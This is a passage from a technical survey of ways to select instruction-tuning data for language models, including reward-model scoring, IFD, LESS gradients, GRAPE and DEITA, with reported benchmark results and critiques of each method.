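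Developers still have to combine the five scores to rank responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 in the ratings, so the five attributes provide much less information than five independent ones would.

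NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the same design on a 340-billion-parameter model. The reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in 92.0% of RewardBench comparisons. On the pairs hardest to tell apart, it was right 87% of the time, while the LLM judge that NVIDIA had been using to rank responses was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. NVIDIA switched to the reward model for ranking, and also used it to score synthetic dialogues and drop those below a fixed threshold.

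Even when scores share a common scale, a fixed threshold can remove more answers to difficult questions than to easy ones, and those may be the answers a student model most needs. When NVIDIA scored answers from a single model, Mixtral, their average helpfulness was higher on synthetic prompts than on prompts from real users, which NVIDIA attributes to the real prompts being harder.

### Why the weights matter

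Take two responses to one question. Response A is long and pleasant to read but half wrong, and response B is short and correct.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.6, −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 3.6 and B scores 2.8. With the second, A scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.0 and B scores 3.4. The ratings are the same, so which response enters the training set depends only on the weights.

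A single-score model also makes this trade-off, but inside the network, where a developer cannot see or change it. The main benefit of scoring several attributes separately is that the developer can notice when length counts too much and change a weight without retraining, though someone then has to choose the weights.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights don't suit every prompt, because safety should count heavily when a user asks about poisons but hardly at all when they ask about fractions. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weight of each objective based on the prompt.

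One multi-objective reward model combines a frozen Llama-3 8B reward model, already trained on preference pairs, with a linear layer that predicts ratings on 19 objectives from eight datasets. The argument for training on ratings is that preference pairs discard information, since two responses rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two rated 2 and 3. Only the linear layer needed fitting, so an ordinary CPU was enough.

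A small second network, the gate, reads the model's representation of the prompt and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and sum to 1. This creates a difficulty with length. Most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, and without negative weights the gate can't cancel that out. So ArmoRM first subtracts some of the verbosity score from each objective:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'$$

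Here g_i(x) is the gate's weight for objective i. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λ_i so that the corrected objective has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. The subtraction works like the −0.2 in the example above, but it removes the correlation only on average over that dataset. ArmoRM may still favour longer answers on other data, and it may penalise a long answer that the user asked for.

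The gate was trained on ten sets of preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and it gives each prompt its own mixture of objectives. Comparing scores across prompts is therefore doubtful again, even though the underlying ratings were absolute.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the pairwise model it was built on and 89.3 for the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. Most of its improvement over the pairwise model came on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and hard chat pairs (65.1 to 76.8), while its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the gate and the length correction from the effect of the extra training data.

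### Keeping the best of several answers

Besides filtering, developers use reward scores to build preference pairs or to weight examples. The use that suits a pairwise score best is rejection sampling. For each prompt, a model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes on the highest-scoring one:

$$y^{*} = \underset{i \in \{1,\ldots,n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x, y_i)$$

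All n responses answer the same prompt, so the constant c(x) has no effect. Wang, Xiong and colleagues list Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 among the models trained this way.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, measured how much the choice of answer affects the fine-tuned model. Their pool had 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 19 models and a reward score for every answer. They selected 1,000 instructions, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on them, and varied which answer they kept. The fine-tuned model scored 5.125 on MT-Bench when trained on the highest-scoring answers, 5.048 when trained on random picks from the top five, and 4.613 when trained on random picks from all 19. The 19 models range from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, so part of this gain may come from picking answers by stronger models, which differs from picking the best of several answers by one model.

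The rest of CrowdSelect uses the 19 scores to judge the instruction. An instruction is "difficult" if its average score is low, "separable" if its scores vary a lot, and "stable" if larger models in a family tend to score higher than smaller ones. Adding the prompt constant c(x) to every score changes the average, and therefore the difficulty, but not the variance or the ranking, so difficulty should be the least reliable of the three. Selecting by difficulty did give the lowest MT-Bench score for the pretrained Llama model (4.738, against 5.056 for separability and 5.088 for stability), but it gave a slightly higher score than the other two for the instruction-tuned version.

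The full method puts the three metrics on a common scale, adds them with double weight on stability, and draws equally from ten clusters of similar instructions. The table compares it with random selection on MT-Bench and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests where a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed model.

| Student | MT-Bench, before training | MT-Bench, random | MT-Bench, CrowdSelect | Arena-Hard, before training | Arena-Hard, random | Arena-Hard, CrowdSelect |
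|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.302 | 4.406 | 5.125 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.200 | 6.356 | 7.103 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.043 | 6.500 | 6.625 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.138 | 6.793 | 7.131 | 81.6 | 78.2 | 85.2 |

CrowdSelect beat random selection in every comparison, though it did not raise Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's MT-Bench score above its starting point. For Qwen2.5-3B, separability alone scored 7.075, higher than the combination. The random baseline also picked a random answer to each instruction, which makes CrowdSelect look better by comparison. For Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the instructions accounts for only about 0.2 of the 0.7-point lead, and choosing the best answer accounts for about 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 judged both tests, so preferences it shares with the reward models could explain some of the lead.

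### Filtering a pool by reward

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) needed a filter for *Magpie* because they could produce almost unlimited data. They gave an assistant model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible instruction. They then had the model answer it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct produced a million examples this way, and the 8B version produced three million.

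Their filter for the 70B data dropped instructions rated below average, duplicates, and responses with a reward of −12 or less, and then kept the 300,000 longest responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the result and compared it with unfiltered sets:

| Data from the 70B model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 300,000, unfiltered | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.9% |
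| All 1 million, unfiltered | 24.16% | 23.93% | 16.7% |
| 300,000, filtered | 25.08% | 29.47% | 18.9% |

The filtered set did better than an unfiltered set more than three times its size. Filtering data from the 8B model had almost no benefit. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.99% to 22.66% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 15.8% to 14.9%.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the reward model. Length could also explain it, but a model trained on 338,000 examples chosen by a stricter filter without the length step still reached 24.85% on the length-controlled test. The instruction ratings may account for most of the result. The reward threshold of −12 is also very low. Xu and colleagues describe the reward filter as a way to remove low-quality responses such as repetitions and refusals, so the experiment provides little evidence about finer judgements.

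Two of the filters test the prompt-constant argument. One required a reward above −12. The other was otherwise identical but required the response to score higher than the pretrained model's own answer to the same instruction, which cancels c(x). The second is sounder in theory, but the fixed threshold did slightly better, with a length-controlled win rate of 25.15% against 24.20%. That difference is smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 1.3. If the threshold removes only broken responses, errors in the offsets may rarely matter.

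As an alternative to dropping examples, Wang, Dong and colleagues labelled each example with its predicted attribute scores and trained the model to write a response that fits the labels. They then asked it for responses with the highest helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and medium complexity and verbosity. When trained on Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced dataset of uneven quality, the model scored 7.44 on MT-Bench and 57.1% on TruthfulQA, compared with 6.75 and 51.4% for plain SFT. With a cleaner synthetic dataset, MT-Bench rose only from 7.96 to 8.17 and TruthfulQA fell by about a point. Reward scores seem to help most when the data contains both good and bad responses.

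### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) gives reason to doubt this practice. It reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

RewardBench 2 replaces RewardBench with a harder test, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, and in most categories the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The best model in mid-2025, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an LLM judge, scored 79.5% overall but beat the Skywork model on mathematics, 89.8% to 77.6%.

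Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it selects answers. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven evaluations, and each of 113 reward models selected the answers it scored highest. The accuracy of these selections had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. This is good evidence for using the benchmark to choose a reward model for rejection sampling, although the experiment tested only the selected answers, not a model trained on them.

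Reinforcement learning gave a different result when Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 of the reward models. The model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO version reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about the DPO level. Some of the top-scoring ones barely helped, because they came from a different model family than the model being trained or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend using the best reward model's training recipe with one's own model and data instead of downloading that reward model.

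Later work supports the point about prompts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement from reinforcement learning, while their accuracy on examples from the training set predicted that improvement much better. For data selection, this suggests testing a reward model on a few hundred labelled examples from the pool it will filter.

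### Over-optimising the score

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a strong enough search for high scores will find responses that exploit its errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

The standard experiment is from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators, so the researchers could measure the true reward as they trained against an imperfect copy. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from where it started. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

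$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. Up to the peak the proxy is useful, and nothing in the proxy score shows when the peak has passed.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows how large the fall can be. It studies reward models that write out a verdict, and tracks the gold rating of models trained against them. With one reward model that reasoned before answering, the rating peaked at 803 and then dropped to 501. With an untrained version of the same reward model, the rating had reached 542 by that point. Stopping at the peak would therefore have favored the trained reward model, even though it did worse by the end of the run.

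Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate the problem.

Rejection sampling applies less pressure. Keeping the best of n responses moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples and 3.6 for a hundred. Performance can still rise and then fall as n grows. Combining several reward models reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that picking the top-scoring response can make results worse when the reward model is flawed. CrowdSelect may show this with only 19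 candidates. When Li, Yang and colleagues selected instructions by difficulty alone, training on a random pick from the five top-scoring answers produced a better student than training on the top-scoring answer (4.870 versus 4.738 on MT-Bench).

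## Can the model being trained show which examples it needs?

An example's value depends on the student that trains on it, but a grader or reward model gives it the same score for every student. Several methods therefore compute the score from the student itself, using its loss on the response, the answers it writes, or the gradients the example would produce. Most of these methods beat random selection in their developers' own tests, usually on pools of 300,000 examples or fewer, but the scores often work nearly as well when a different model computes them.

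### Loss with and without the instruction

The simplest signal is the student's average loss per token on the response, or its perplexity, which is e raised to that average. Selecting the responses with the highest values should find those the student is least able to write. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried this, they mostly selected very short responses, and the method did worse than random selection. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so short responses are concentrated at both ends of the ranking.

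Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) to separate the difficulty of following the instruction from the difficulty of the text. IFD divides the loss on the response given the instruction by the loss on the same response alone:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

L(y | x) is the average SFT loss per response token, and L(y) is the same average without x. Suppose a response has a loss of 2.0 without the instruction and 1.2 with it. Its IFD is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, so the instruction removed 40% of the loss. A value near 1 means that the instruction barely lowered the loss, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the student cannot yet follow it. A value above 1 means that the instruction made the response less likely, and they discard the example as mismatched. They then select the remaining examples with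 the highest scores.

This puts the supposedly best examples right next to the worst. A response unrelated to its instruction should score about 1, so a small fluctuation decides whether it is discarded at 1.01 or ranked at the top at 0.99.

IFD also depends on the kind of task. In the Alpaca dataset, the top 5% by IFD consists largely of requests to write stories, generate lists and explain concepts, while the bottom 5% is full of requests to edit or rewrite a sentence. An instruction to correct a sentence contains most of the response, so the loss on the response drops sharply once the model has read the instruction. A request for a story leaves nearly all the wording open. This probably explains why Ivison and colleagues found that IFD did far better than random selection on AlpacaEval and far worse on SQuAD. SQuAD answers are copied from a passage in the prompt, and IFD ranks such examples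 near the bottom.

Before scoring, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student for one epoch on 1,000 varied examples to give it some ability to follow instructions. Then they trained LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 examples. Three people judged its answers to 100 instructions against those of a model trained on the full set. By majority vote, it won 49 comparisons, tied 25 and lost 26. With the top 10% of WizardLM, a pool of about 70,000 more complex examples, the result was closer, at 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses. Compared with training on the full set, the Alpaca selection raised the average score on four benchmarks with fixed answers from 50.21 to 52.06, but lowered the MMLU score from 41.73 to 36.51. The WizardLM selection lowered the average from 52.79 to 51.59.

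On Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge, models trained on a random 5%, 10% or 15% of the data all lost to the full-data model, while those trained on high-IFD examples beat it. Models trained on examples selected by the response's loss given the instruction, without dividing by its loss without the instruction, also lost clearly. Selecting the lowest IFD scores produced the worst models.

### Scoring only the informative tokens

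*T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) uses a second form of IFD, which divides perplexities instead of losses. Both forms equal 1 when the two losses are equal, but they can rank examples differently. The example with losses of 1.2 and 2.0 scores 0.60 as a ratio of losses and e^(−0.8) = 0.45 as a ratio of perplexities. An example with losses of 0.5 and 1.0 scores 0.50 and 0.61, so it ranks below the first example by the ratio of losses but above it by the ratio of perplexities.

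The perplexity form has the advantage that it splits neatly into tokens:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Bigr), \qquad \Delta_t = \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

T is the number of tokens in the response, y_{<t} stands for the tokens before y_t, and Δ_t is how much the instruction helps the model predict y_t. Δ_t is almost zero for many tokens. For example, after "Albert" in a response about a famous scientist, the model can predict "Einstein" with or without the instruction. If every Δ_t were 0.01, the IFD would be 0.99 and the example would rank near the top, even though no part of the response depends much on the instruction. In Alpaca-GPT-4, whose answers come from GPT-4, 22% to 28% of response tokens have a Δ_t this close to zero, depending on the scoring model. T-SHIRT ranks all tokens in the pool by the size of Δ_t and averages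 over only the top 50% or 75%.

T-SHIRT also deals with unstable scores. In one arithmetic example, replacing "average" with "mean" made the IFD drop sharply. The method adds slight random noise to each example's token embeddings 30 times and rescores the example each time. It shortlists the examples with the highest average scores, up to twice the budget, and keeps the half whose scores vary least.

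Fu and colleagues selected 5% of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca-GPT-4 and averaged the trained models' scores on eight benchmarks, two of which use LLM judges. The T-SHIRT row shows results using the top 75% of tokens.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 42.23 | 52.50 |
| Random 5% | 42.99 | 49.70 |
| Longest 5% | 46.82 | 56.88 |
| Highest IFD 5% | 46.94 | 56.81 |
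| T-SHIRT 5% | 47.71 | 57.52 |

Most of T-SHIRT's lead over random selection for Qwen comes from GSM8K, where the model trained on randomly selected examples scored 33.13 and the T-SHIRT model scored 87.19. On the other seven benchmarks, the lead averages about 1.2 points. The 54-point gap on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, suggests a problem with the random model's answers, such as their format, more than a difference in what the examples taught. The longest-response rule comes within a point of T-SHIRT for both students. On a second pool of 300,000 Magpie examples, Fu and colleagues compared T-SHIRT only with IFD and the longest-response rule, not with random selection.

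### Testing the student with demonstrations

A model can often improve at a task when its prompt includes a solved example. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, use this to look for weaknesses. For each example, they find the one with the most similar instruction and put it in the prompt as a demonstration C. Their score, the Model Instruction Weakness Value (MIWV), is the resulting change in loss:

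$$\text{MIWV}(x,y) = L(y \mid x, C) - L(y \mid x)$$

If the loss is 1.2 without the demonstration and 0.9 with it, the score is −0.3, and the student can evidently use the demonstration. If the loss rises to 1.5, the score is +0.3, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the student lacks the underlying ability. But the loss can also rise because the pool contains nothing similar and the demonstration is irrelevant. They accept this because it favours unusual examples and so adds diversity, but it means that a high score does not always indicate a weakness.

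Their most striking result uses 1% of Alpaca (520 examples). Llama-2-7B averaged 56.17 on four benchmarks after training on these and 55.25 after training on all 52,002. With 1% of a 63,655-example WizardLM pool, it averaged 55.45, against 55.02 for the full pool. They ran a random baseline only for the older LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, where an LLM judge preferred the model trained on the full data to the one trained on a random subset. The benchmark gains are therefore hard to interpret, because a random subset can also beat the full pool, as in the Llama column of the table above.

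Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, use each candidate as a demonstration in the prompt and measure how much it lowers the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of related examples, on the theory that an example that helps in a prompt will also help in training. This lets them check whether hard examples are also useful. The top tenth by IFD and the top tenth by influence on other examples shared only 10.1% of their members in Alpaca-GPT-4 and 14.4% in WizardLM, while two unrelated rankings would share about 10%. Over the full rankings, the correlation was positive but modest, at 0.39 and 0.26 respectively, although the abstract describes it as negative.

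Yet the two criteria produced similar models. Han and Huang trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of each pool, selected by each method, and had GPT-4.1-mini compare each resulting model with one trained on the full pool. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. Their full method, which also weights the influences and excludes near-duplicates, scored 1.215 on Alpaca-GPT-4 and 1.169 on WizardLM, while IFD scored 1.198 and 1.186. Their main comparison has no random baseline, so we can't tell how well a random 10% would have scored.

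### Disagreement among the student's own answers

All the scores above depend on the stored response, and a high loss may only mean that the response has an unusual style. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* ignores the stored response. The student writes five answers to each instruction at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. The method turns each answer into a vector of length 1 and calculates two quantities:

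$$D = 1 - \lVert \bar v \rVert^2, \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

Here v̄ is the mean of the five vectors, and the γ values measure how much the answers vary in each direction, largest first. D is zero when the answers are identical and grows as they spread out. I is zero when they all differ along one line, as they might if they varied only in formality. The final score is 0.6D + 0.4I, and the method selects the highest-scoring examples from each of 1,000 clusters of similar instructions. A high score means that the student gives several quite different answers to the same instruction. The method's weakness is that a wrong stored response does not lower the score.

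The developers selected 10,000 examples from pools of 52,000, 70,000 and 100,000. Across two students, the method beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points on an average of six benchmarks, but the lead depended heavily on the settings. With Llama-3-8B and the smallest pool, the method scored 50.85 and random selection 46.06. Halving the number of clusters to 500 reduced the method's score to 46.23, and doubling it to 2,000 reduced the score to 45.91. Using D or I alone gave less than 44. Since either change in the number of clusters removed all or nearly all of the lead, much of it may come from tuning on the same benchmarks.

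### Gradients and a target set

The signals so far don't take into account what the finished model is for. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from a target set and estimate how much each candidate would lower the student's loss on it. LESS is therefore a form of training data attribution, which developers can also use to trace unwanted behaviour. Write θ for the student's weights, z for a candidate and z′ for a target example. One step of plain gradient descent on z, with learning rate η, changes the loss ℓ on z′ by approximately

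$$\ell(z'; \theta_{\text{new}}) - \ell(z'; \theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(z'; \theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z; \theta)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the candidate also lowers the loss on the target. LESS turns this into a procedure:

1. Warm up the student on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a copy after each. This step uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.
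2. For each candidate and each saved copy, compute the update that the candidate would cause under Adam, the usual training algorithm. Compress it by random projection to 8,192 numbers and store it.
3. Compute the average gradient for each subtask in the target set, compressed in the same way.
4. Measure the cosine similarity between each candidate and each subtask, and add up the results over the saved copies, weighted by the learning rate. Give each candidate its highest score on any subtask, and select the top 5%.

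Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradient vectors. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a dot product would favour them, much as perplexity does. The warm-up is also essential, because the model's gradients before it give almost no information about which examples the model needs. Data selected with gradients from the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave an average score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection. Data selected after the warm-up gave 49.3. Computing the gradients takes 48 hours on one A100 GPU, but selecting for a new target set then takes less than a minute.

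The pool held about 270,000 examples, and the target sets held between 9 and 285. Xia and colleagues tested three student models on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, a set of reading questions in nine languages. LESS beat random selection for every student on every benchmark, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full pool in five of the nine comparisons. For a Bengali reading question, matching by words selected a Bengali example of recovering masked text, and matching by the model's internal representations selected a Bengali example of hate speech detection. LESS selected an English example of the same task as the target, answering a question from a passage.

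They acknowledge that lower loss on a target set doesn't always mean better answers, and suggest that the same procedure could use any differentiable measure. For a target set of preference pairs, the DPO loss is a natural choice. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\bigl(g(y_l) - g(y_w)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla \log P(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log P(y_l \mid x)\bigr)$$

A candidate then scores well if training on it would make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Under the ordinary loss, a candidate can score well by making both responses more likely, for example by teaching a style they share.

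Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested LESS's gradients separately from its rule for picking examples. They used Llama-2-7B, five target tasks and the 200,000-example pool of Ivison and colleagues. They sorted the pool into ten bands by distance from the target set and trained a model on 500 examples from each band. The loss on the target set rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest when distance was measured with LESS gradients. Distances measured with two kinds of embedding that take less compute predicted the loss poorly. But on four of the five tasks, training on the nearest band according to one of these embeddings gave better test scores than training on the nearest band according to LESS, despite a much higher loss.

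LESS scores each candidate by its single best match, so a few easily matched target examples can account for much of the selection. This rule did poorly on three of the five tasks. A round-robin rule, where each target example in turn takes its closest remaining candidate, worked better at small budgets. With this rule, LESS gradients led clearly on three tasks. Nayak and colleagues drew three random baselines at each budget from 500 to 10,000, and random selection often caught up as the budget grew. On another pool, the embeddings, which take less compute, matched or beat LESS.

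### Training on the target set first

The approximation behind LESS is symmetric, since swapping z and z′ leaves the product unchanged. The drop in target loss from training on a candidate is therefore about equal to the drop in the candidate's loss from training on the target. In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) use this symmetry to avoid storing gradients. They train the student on 4,096 random examples from the pool, briefly train a copy on the target set, and compare the two models' predictions for every remaining candidate. They repeat this after each of four epochs and average the results. The candidates whose predictions change most score highest.

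Short examples again score too high, so Jain and colleagues divide the pool into ten bands by length and select equally from each. In their main results, they fill only half the budget this way and draw the other half at random. Each score estimates the benefit of adding one example to a random set, so it becomes less accurate as the set grows less random. The random half also helps keep the selection diverse. This mix did better than using only top-scored examples in three of five setups.

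The pool had only 36,864 examples, and the random baseline covered ten runs. With 8,192 selected examples, the method had lower test loss than random selection in all five setups and lower test loss than LESS in four. At some budgets, the gain matched or exceeded that from doubling the number of examples. However, the instruction-tuning results are reported only as loss, and the findings of Nayak and colleagues give reason to doubt that the gains carry over fully to task scores. The target set of 1,024 examples was also much larger than those used for LESS.

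### Does the score have to come from the student?

These scores mostly work no worse when a model other than the student computes them, which suggests that they don't measure gaps in that particular student. Fu and colleagues computed their scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with GPT-2, a far smaller and older model. Xia and colleagues used gradients from Llama-2-7B to select data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. In six comparisons, Llama-2-7B's gradients did better than the student's own in three, worse in two and the same in one. With answer divergence, swapping the scoring model between Llama and Qwen lowered performance by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

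This reduces the compute these methods need, because a small model can score examples for a large one. It also suggests that the scores mostly reflect the example itself, or how closely it resembles the target set, and only slightly reflect what the particular model being trained lacks.

### Hard examples or familiar ones?

Selecting by IFD or perplexity favours responses to which the student assigns low probability. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, argue for the reverse. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the pretrained student assigns the highest probability. Suppose three models solve a geometry problem correctly, and the student's average losses on their solutions are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. GRAPE keeps the solution with a loss of 0.4, whereas perplexity selection would keep the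 one with a loss of 1.6. They reason that fine-tuning on unfamiliar text pulls the student away from what it learned in pretraining and may damage abilities it already has.

They first tested this on about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic instructions, with responses from several models, and removed those with wrong answers. The table shows average scores on coding and mathematics tests.

| Responses used for training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
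|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 |
| Only from Llama-3.1-405B, the strongest source | 32.7 | 38.8 |
| Three times as many, chosen at random | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| GRAPE | 36.3 | 41.5 |

Both students learned more from the familiar responses than from the strongest model's responses. The random set was three times larger, so it is not an ordinary baseline. Much of its low Llama score also comes from one mathematics test, where training on it gave 11.2, compared with 31.0 for the original dataset. In a second experiment, with 350,400 instructions and about 1.03 million responses, Zhang and colleagues did include a baseline with randomly chosen responses for each instruction. They also found that training on the least probable responses hurt performance.

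GRAPE conflicts less with IFD than it appears to, because IFD chooses between examples with different instructions and GRAPE chooses between responses to the same instruction. A high IFD score may therefore indicate a task the student can't do, while differences in probability under GRAPE come mainly from wording and the order of the steps. A developer could use both by selecting hard instructions with IFD and then, for each one, the correct response to which the student assigns the highest probability.

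When a pool has only one response per instruction, a high loss may mean a new skill, an unfamiliar style or a mistake, and the loss alone cannot distinguish them. Favoring familiar responses has a limit too, because the most familiar ones are those the student would have written itself. Their loss is already low, so training on them changes the student little. Zhang and colleagues warn that sampling only from the student can reinforce its biases and stop it from gaining new knowledge, so they take candidate responses from other models and use the student only to choose among them.

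## How are complexity and diversity measured and combined with quality?

Most of the scores described so far rate one example at a time. They leave out complexity, which is how much an instruction asks for, and diversity, which is how varied the whole dataset is. In 2023, two methods, InsTag and DEITA, measured both. Selecting data by complexity, diversity and quality together has usually beaten random selection, but diversity filters can do harm when all the data covers one narrow skill.

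### Counting tags

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT label each instruction with tags of its own choosing, because they thought no fixed list would cover open conversation. This produced over 100,000 different tags, many with the same meaning, so they cleaned the list in four steps:

1. Drop every tag that occurs fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
2. Standardise capitals, punctuation and word endings, so that "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve" become one tag. This left 7,157.
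3. Cluster the tags' embeddings and merge those that mean nearly the same, such as "information request" and "request for more information". This left 6,587.
4. Merge tags that almost always occur together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

GPT-4 found no wrong tag on 96.1% of the instructions it checked.

The complexity of an instruction is its number of tags, and the diversity of a set is the share of all tags that occur in it. To select examples, Lu and colleagues sorted the pool by number of tags and went down the list, keeping each instruction that added a tag not yet covered. They repeated this until they had 6,000 examples, clearing the record of covered tags after each pass. The pool of 306,044 instructions averaged 4.48 tags each, while the selection averaged 16.56 and covered every tag. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the selection scored 6.44 on MT-Bench,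 compared with 6.39 for Vicuna, which used the same base model and about 125,000 examples.

They also varied the number of tags per instruction and the tag coverage separately. In ten sets with full coverage and averages from 6.7 to 16.6 tags per instruction, scores tended to rise with the number of tags, though not reliably between neighbouring levels. All ten sets beat a random one, but the random set covered only 71.9% of the tags, so wider coverage may explain part of the gap. With the average fixed at 5.0 tags, higher coverage also raised scores, except between 50% and 90% coverage, where they plateaued.

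Neither measure uses the response, so an instruction with 16 tags and a wrong answer ranks above one with 5 tags and a right answer.

### DEITA: grading variants together

Liu and colleagues added response quality as a criterion in DEITA (Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Alignment). To avoid the bunched grades that LLM graders tend to give, they had ChatGPT rewrite the instruction in each of 2,000 Alpaca examples five times in a row, by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more specific or requiring more reasoning steps. ChatGPT then ranked and scored the original and its five rewrites in a single prompt.

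Grading versions of a prompt together spreads their scores out more than grading each one separately. ChatGPT gave a request for a birthday wish for an animal lover 8 out of 10, and gave three increasingly elaborate versions 8, 7 and 8, when it graded each separately. When it graded all four together, the scores were 1, 2, 4 and 6.

Liu and colleagues did the same for quality, using ChatGPT to rewrite the response to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed, criteria that leave out correctness. In one of their examples, the task is to give the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. The scores of four versions of the answer rise from 2 to 5, mainly because the later ones add general praise for the book, and the procedure does not check whether the book exists. The quality score therefore probably rewards fullness at least as much as accuracy.

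Finally, DEITA fine-tunes two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, one to predict complexity scores and one to predict quality scores. These small scorers can rate a whole pool without further calls to ChatGPT. For a conversation with several turns, DEITA adds up the scores of each turn, which favours long conversations.

### Choosing examples greedily

DEITA multiplies complexity c by quality q, so an example needs a reasonable score on both. An example with c = 6 and q = 1 gets 6, while one with c = 3 and q = 3 gets 9. Adding the scores would reverse their order, giving the first example 7 and the second 6.

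The method then goes down the list from the highest product. It adds each example unless its cosine similarity to the closest example already chosen is 0.9 or more, and stops when it reaches the budget. Suppose the pool has four examples and the budget is three:

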